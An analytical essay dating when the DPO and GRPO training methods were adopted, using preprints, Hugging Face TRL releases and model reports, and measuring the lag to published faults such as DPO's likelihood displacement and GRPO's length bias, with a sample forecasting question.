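DPO and GRPO each have a preprint, a trainer in TRL and well-known models trained with them, so most of the proxies apply to both. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date, and an empty cell means that no dated record establishes one.

| Event | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | May 2023 | February 2024 |
| Citation threshold | | |
| First merge into TRL | 13 July to 2 August 2023 | 13 to 29 January 2025 (probable) |
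| First release in TRL | 2 August 2023 | 29 January 2025 |
| First support in OpenRLHF | | |
| First notable public checkpoint | | |
| First major model report stating use | By July 2024 (Llama 3) | By January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| First confirmed use by a closed frontier lab | None found | None found |

### Where the dates come from

Preprint numbers begin with the year and month of submission, so the DPO paper dates from May 2023 and the DeepSeekMath paper from February 2024. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation credits GRPO to the DeepSeekMath paper, by Zhihong Shao and eight co-authors.

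Von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026), TRL's page on a mirror of PyPI, lists the date of every release since March 2020. Version 0.5.0 came out on 2 August 2023 and version 0.14.0 on 29 January 2025. Such dates are accurate to within a few days. The page dates version 1.0.0 to 30 March 2026, between the two dates Hugging Face gives elsewhere.

*v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer* lists pull request 416, which added the DPO trainer, among the changes since version 0.4.7. That version came out on 13 July 2023, so the maintainers merged the trainer in the 20 days between then and the August release of v0.5.0.

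The best evidence for when GRPO was merged into TRL is a Hugging Face dataset of comments from TRL's GitHub repository. On 13 January 2025 a bot posted a documentation preview for pull request 2565, so the request was open by then. Two days later TRL maintainer Quentin Gallouédec wrote out GRPO's formula term by term in the same thread. The comments don't directly show that the request added the GRPO trainer, but he would have had little other reason to explain the formula there. The merge probably happened between 13 January and the next release, 0.14.0, on 29 January.

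The pull request for TRL's GRPO trainer was open at least a week before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, so Hugging Face had begun the work for some other reason. Anyone who had only the release dates would conclude that R1 prompted it, because TRL version 0.14.0 came out nine days after R1. R1 may still have hurried the release, and it probably explains much of the trainer's later popularity.

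The dates for model reports are weaker. Hugging Face says Meta used DPO to post-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek used GRPO for R1. Lambert and Timbers's survey dates Llama 3 to July 2024 and R1 to January 2025. Developers may have reported using either method for earlier models, so these are only the latest possible dates for the first report of each.

The comparison published with TRL 1.0 shows that OpenRLHF supported both DPO and GRPO by 31 March 2026. That date is too late to be a useful upper bound, since it falls nearly three years after the DPO preprint and two years after DeepSeekMath. OpenRLHF's commit history would give a tighter bound.

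Filling in the citation row would require a count with a stated database, denominator and threshold. A search for the correct full names could miss relevant texts, because the names are sometimes wrong even in sources where one would expect care. The release notes that introduced the DPO trainer expand the abbreviation as "Direct Policy Optimization", and the newsletter Kaitchup expands GRPO as "Group Regularized Policy Optimization". Searching for the abbreviations as well would catch both texts.

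No closed frontier lab has a confirmed date for adopting DPO or GRPO. OpenAI's index of its models lists PPO and supervised fine-tuning, but only for a few old models, so it can't show what OpenAI did after DPO and GRPO became public.

### Provisional dates for released models

The checkpoint row is empty because the release months usually given for the early models come from recall, not from their repositories, and Rogers distrusted recall as a way of dating adoption. The months below are plausible enough to test an argument, but before publishing a lag based on them, a researcher should check each month against the repository's history and each model's training method against the developer's own report.

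| Model | Developer | Method | Provisional month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Hugging Face | DPO | October 2023 |
| Tülu 2 | Allen Institute for AI | DPO | November 2023 |
| Mixtral Instruct | Mistral | DPO | December 2023 |
| Llama 3 (first models) | Meta | DPO, with other methods | April 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | GRPO | May 2024 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | GRPO | September 2024 |

Kaitchup, a secondhand source, supports part of the last row by listing Qwen2.5 and R1 as models trained with GRPO. It doesn't specify which Qwen2.5 models or which stage of their training. Alibaba released a family of models under that name, so a coder would have to find out whether GRPO was applied to the general models, the mathematics models or both.

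The date for Llama 3 also depends on whether we use the first release or the detailed description of the recipe. Meta released the first models under that name in April, and the full report included in Lambert and Timbers's survey followed in July. If Meta changed the recipe in between, only the July date applies to the recipe in the report.

### How far apart the proxies lie

From records alone, the proxy dates for DPO run from May 2023 to July 2024, a spread of 14 months, and those for GRPO run from February 2024 to January 2025, a spread of 11 months. All the figures here count from calendar month to calendar month, so each can be off by up to a month.

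That result is misleading because Llama 3 is a late example of DPO. If the provisional months are right, using Zephyr instead moves DPO's first notable checkpoint and first model report to October 2023. DPO's spread then shrinks to 5 months, or to 6 if Zephyr, at 7 billion parameters, is too small to count as major and Tülu 2 replaces it. GRPO's spread stays at 11 months because the TRL release is still that far from the preprint. On these dates, DPO's proxies are closer together than GRPO's. The provisional months still need checking, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse that result.

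The order of events differs too. TRL supported DPO about three months after the preprint, before the well-known models that used it came out. TRL's GRPO release came after the models, about eight months after DeepSeek-V2 and four months after Qwen2.5. A researcher who dated GRPO by library support would miss most of a year in which at least two large developers were using it.

One reason for the difference is that GRPO takes more work to support. DPO needs only a fixed set of preference pairs and a new loss function, so it fitted easily into a library that could already fine-tune models. GRPO has to generate several answers to every prompt during training, which is slow. In the same week as the GRPO request, Gallouédec tested vLLM, a program for fast text generation, in another TRL pull request. He reported that it made the run 2.2 times as fast, even though he had to use a slower number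 format because the default one gave noticeably worse results. Hugging Face's notes for version 0.16.0, from March 2025, list a further change that made GRPO training six times as fast.

Trainers that generate text were also awkward to maintain. That week a contributor proposed a shared base for PPO, RLOO and similar methods. Gallouédec replied that the maintainers had tried this several times and it added more complexity than it removed, so he preferred to duplicate code. Each new method of this kind therefore added another large trainer to maintain. In Griliches's terms, much of GRPO's delay in TRL was a lag in availability. DeepSeek had no such lag because it invented GRPO and had its own training code.

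DPO's early dates come partly from one organisation, Hugging Face, which maintains TRL and also trained Zephyr. When an organisation adds a method to its library and then releases a model trained with it, the library and checkpoint dates will naturally be close. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of wide adoption than agreement between dates from unrelated developers. GRPO's early dates come from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and its library date comes from Hugging Face, so they had less reason to coincide.

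### Did use come before attention?

It is harder to test whether GRPO's use in released models preceded its rise in citations, because nobody has published the date when those citations crossed a threshold. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* attributes GRPO's popularity largely to R1, which suggests that citations rose mainly after R1's release in January 2025. If so, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5 came before the rise, but this inference relies on one paper's account. A monthly count of papers citing DeepSeekMath or R1 would settle the question if it excluded the many that cite R1 only as a model.

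The issue tracker for Hugging Face's TRL offers some evidence of how quickly attention to GRPO grew. In about September 2025, when version 0.22 was current, it had 101 issues labelled GRPO and at most 56 labelled DPO (32 under one label and 24 under another, with possible overlap).

| Method | Months in TRL | Labelled issues | Issues per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25 | At most 56 | At most 2.2 |
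| GRPO | 7 | 101 | About 14 |

GRPO's rate is about six times as high, but some of that gap comes from the growth of the library. Of the 1,207 issues ever opened, 761 came from the previous year, and GRPO's seven months all fell within that busy period. People also open issues when something breaks, and a new trainer that generates text has more ways to break than an old one that doesn't. Still, the figures fit a method that many developers took up soon after they could run it, rather than one whose use in the library grew slowly since the preprint.

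The maintainers' summary of the TRL library changed later still. For version 0.22, it listed supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO as examples of what TRL can do. For version 1.0.0, from March 2026, it listed supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. GRPO replaced PPO in the summary at least seven months after the GRPO trainer came out, even though GRPO had far more labelled issues than PPO (101 against 22) by the time of the earlier description. Such documentation can be a very late proxy, because nobody has to update it when practice changes.

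### DPO and the falling likelihood of preferred answers

DPO trains a model to minimise the loss

L = −log σ(β[(log π(y₁) − log π₀(y₁)) − (log π(y₂) − log π₀(y₂))])

Here y₁ is the preferred answer to a prompt and y₂ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer y the probability π(y), and the model it started from gives it π₀(y). The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

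The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. It falls if the preferred answer becomes more likely, but it also falls if both become less likely and the rejected one drops further. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 4 and that of the rejected answer by 10. The gap grows from 0 to 6 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44, even though the preferred answer is now about 55 times less likely than before.

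The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair. This is harmless if it goes to a rewording of the preferred answer, but Razin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. They called the effect likelihood displacement. Pal and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Smaug* that the DPO loss can make preferred answers less likely, and had proposed a modified loss to prevent it.

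The failure date therefore depends on what counts as the fault. If it is a falling likelihood, the date is February 2024, when Pal and colleagues reported it in a preprint, before Razin and colleagues did. If it is harmful behaviour that results from the fall, the better choice is October 2024, the date of the preprint by Razin and colleagues. Both months are provisional in the same way as those for the models. In the next table, "record" means that a dated record supports the adoption date, and "provisional" means that the date still needs checking.

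| Adoption date for DPO | Status of date | Lag to February 2024 (months) | Lag to October 2024 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, May 2023 | Record | 9 | 17 |
| TRL release, August 2023 | Record | 6 | 14 |
| Zephyr, October 2023 | Provisional | 4 | 12 |
| Llama 3 report, July 2024 | Record | −5 | 3 |

The lag runs from −5 to 17 months for one method and one family of faults. The choice of proxy moves it by 14 months and the choice of failure report by 8. The negative value means that the fault was already public when Meta described how it had trained Llama 3, not that anybody found the fault before using DPO. This matters for a study of how developers respond to known faults, because Meta either accepted the fault or found a way around it.

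If a researcher trusts only the year of the paper by Razin and colleagues, the failure date could be any month of 2024. The lag is then 8 to 19 months from the preprint and 5 to 16 months from the TRL release. From the Llama 3 report it is −6 to 5 months, so the failure date could fall before or after that report.

### GRPO and the length of wrong answers

The formula that Gallouédec copied into the TRL discussion contains the cause of GRPO's length bias. Without the limit on large updates, it is

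J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ [ρᵢₜAᵢ − βDᵢₜ]

The model writes G answers to a prompt, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. Aᵢ is the answer's score relative to its group. For each token t, ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and Dᵢₜ is the penalty for departing from the reference model.

Gallouédec noticed that DeepSeekMath updates the model only once for each batch of answers, so every ρᵢₜ is 1 at the time of the update. Averaging Aᵢ over the tokens of an answer then gives Aᵢ, whatever the answer's length. The Aᵢ in a group add up to zero, so they cancel and only the penalty remains. He concluded that the objective "just minimizes the KL divergence" from the reference model.

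That is true of the objective's value but not of its gradient, which is what changes the model. ρᵢₜ equals 1 at that moment but still varies with the model's weights, so the scores still affect the update. Apart from the constant 1/G, each token's contribution to the gradient is weighted by Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, so the length remains in the gradient even though it cancels in the value. This may be partly why the bias was easy to overlook, even for someone who had written out every term.

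For example, if two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58.

| Answer | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Training discourages each token of a long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of a short one, which favours longer wrong answers. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones. Wrong answers should therefore grow longer over training, which wastes computing time and can look like deeper reasoning.

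Liu and colleagues (2025) identified the problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. According to the documentation for the training library verl (spelled veRL in earlier tables), they claim the problem makes responses artificially longer, "especially for incorrect outputs". Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every answer instead of by each answer's length. If the constant is 1,000, every token of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.00058, however long the answer is.

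The verl documentation attributes the longer responses to the way GRPO normalises rewards within a group, but the first setting it recommends turns off a separate part of the formula, the averaging over each answer's length. The difference matters for dating because a developer could have dropped either the division by the group's standard deviation or the division by length and kept the other. Only developers who divided by length adopted the part that causes longer responses. If some PPO code averaged its loss in the same way, the fault is older than GRPO and the lag should start with that code.

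The preprint by Liu and colleagues dates from March 2025. DAPO came out the same month and also changed the averaging, through a component that Hugging Face lists as "Token-level Loss". TRL's maintainers may have changed it too, since the notes for version 0.16.0, released on 22 March 2025, include the line "[GRPO] Fix loss normalization". That line doesn't show what was wrong, so the code change would have to confirm that the fix counts as a discovery of the length bias. If it does, TRL's newest release used the original loss for only 52 days.

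| Adoption date for GRPO | Status of date | Lag to March 2025 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, February 2024 | Record | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Provisional | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | Provisional | 6 |
| R1 and TRL release, January 2025 | Record | 2 |
| INTELLECT-2 and Skywork-OR1 reports, May 2025 | Record | −2 |
| GRPO replaces PPO in TRL's summary, August 2025 to March 2026 | Record | −12 to −5 |

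INTELLECT-2 and Skywork-OR1 are open reasoning models whose developers reported training them with GRPO or a modified form of it. Their date would apply if adoption required reports from several developers and these two completed the count. Earlier reports by other developers would make the date earlier, so −2 is the lowest value this criterion can give. The model dates also assume that each developer kept the division by length, which the name "GRPO" doesn't guarantee. INTELLECT-2 changed how the method limits updates, and Skywork-OR1 added a term that encourages more varied output.

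A plausible explanation for the drop from 13 months to 2 is that only a few developers, with their own code, used GRPO for most of its first year. Then R1 drew attention to it, TRL made it easy to run, and within about two months several groups had changed the same part of the formula. Most of the 13 months counted from the preprint therefore passed without much outside scrutiny, while the 2 months counted from January 2025 show how long the fault lasted once many people were looking.

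### Which fault came to light sooner?

The two cases also show that comparing lags can mislead, even with the same proxy for both recipes. The next table uses only the preprint and the TRL release, whose dates come from records. DPO's two failure months, however, are provisional.

| Proxy | DPO, to Pal and colleagues | DPO, to Razin and colleagues | GRPO, to Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
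| Preprint | 9 | 17 | 13 |
| TRL release | 6 | 14 | 2 |

If we date the discovery of DPO's fault to the paper by Pal and colleagues, it took four months less to find than GRPO's when counting from the preprint, but four months more when counting from the TRL release. If we use the paper by Razin and colleagues instead, GRPO's fault was found faster by both proxies. These two methods are therefore not enough to show that developers have become quicker at finding faults.

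The proxies disagree because DPO reached the library 3 months after its preprint and GRPO 11 months after. Reporting both lags for each method, one from the preprint and one from the method's arrival in the library, is more informative than picking one, because the difference between them is how long the method existed before outsiders could easily run it.

### Choosing a proxy by purpose

A study of how long users were exposed to a fault should start with the first released model that many people used. For GRPO, that is R1 at the latest and perhaps DeepSeek-V2, which gives a lag of 2 to 10 months. For DPO, the lag to the paper by Razin and colleagues is 12 months if the study starts with Zephyr and 3 if it starts with the Llama 3 report. Download figures can help decide which model had enough users. The preprint is a poor starting point because nobody outside the lab is exposed to a method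 before a model trained with it is released. The TRL release is equally poor for GRPO because people could use models trained with GRPO before TRL supported it.

The TRL release is a good earliest date for a method's spread among open developers, because it marks when people without their own training code could start using it. The next measure should be a count of developers who uploaded models with the method's tag. The two methods are not quite comparable on this count. According to Hugging Face's release notes, version 0.12.0 of TRL, released on 1 November 2024, introduced fuller automatic model cards, with links to the starting model, the data and the paper behind the method. DPO had been in the library for 15 months by then, while GRPO has had these cards since its first release. Counting models by the paper link would therefore miss many early DPO models and make GRPO seem to have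 spread faster than it did. Counting by tag is safer, since more than 2,000 models already had the "dpo" tag in May 2024.

The evidence is weakest for dating frontier practice. There is no confirmed use of either method by a closed lab, so the adoption date should be recorded as a range with no end. The preprint isn't a safe lower limit, because a lab could have developed a similar method earlier on its own. R1's release isn't an upper limit either, since a closed lab may have used PPO or an unpublished method throughout. A researcher can date DeepSeek's use of GRPO quite well, but should label that date as DeepSeek's rather than as the date for frontier labs in general.

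### A sample forecasting question

A forecasting question forces the same decisions as an adoption date, because somebody has to resolve it without arguing about what adoption means. The following example concerns open developers who use TRL:

> This question covers every Hugging Face account that created a public model between 1 January and 31 March 2027 with the tag "trl" and either "dpo" or "grpo". Will at least 60 per cent of these accounts have created such a model tagged "grpo"? The answer will come from the Hub's public model listing, as retrieved on 15 April 2027.

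The population is a set of accounts, so a hobbyist with a hundred test runs counts once. The threshold is 60 per cent. The source is the public listing, which must be retrieved by 15 April, and models must have been created by 31 March. Suppose 300 accounts qualify, of which 120 uploaded only DPO models, 150 only GRPO models and 30 both. Then 180 of the 300 accounts, or exactly 60 per cent, have a GRPO model, so GRPO meets the threshold.

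The script by Gallouédec on Hugging Face could collect the data. Each model's name begins with the account name, so no other source is needed. To prevent disputes, the question should specify that tags must match exactly in lower case, and that the person who resolves it will exclude quantised copies and publish the saved list.

Before opening the question, its author should run the same query for an earlier quarter. If 95 per cent of accounts already had a GRPO model, a 60 per cent threshold would make the question trivial, and a higher one would be more informative. TRL has produced the fuller model cards for both methods since January 2025, so the November 2024 change won't favour either method.
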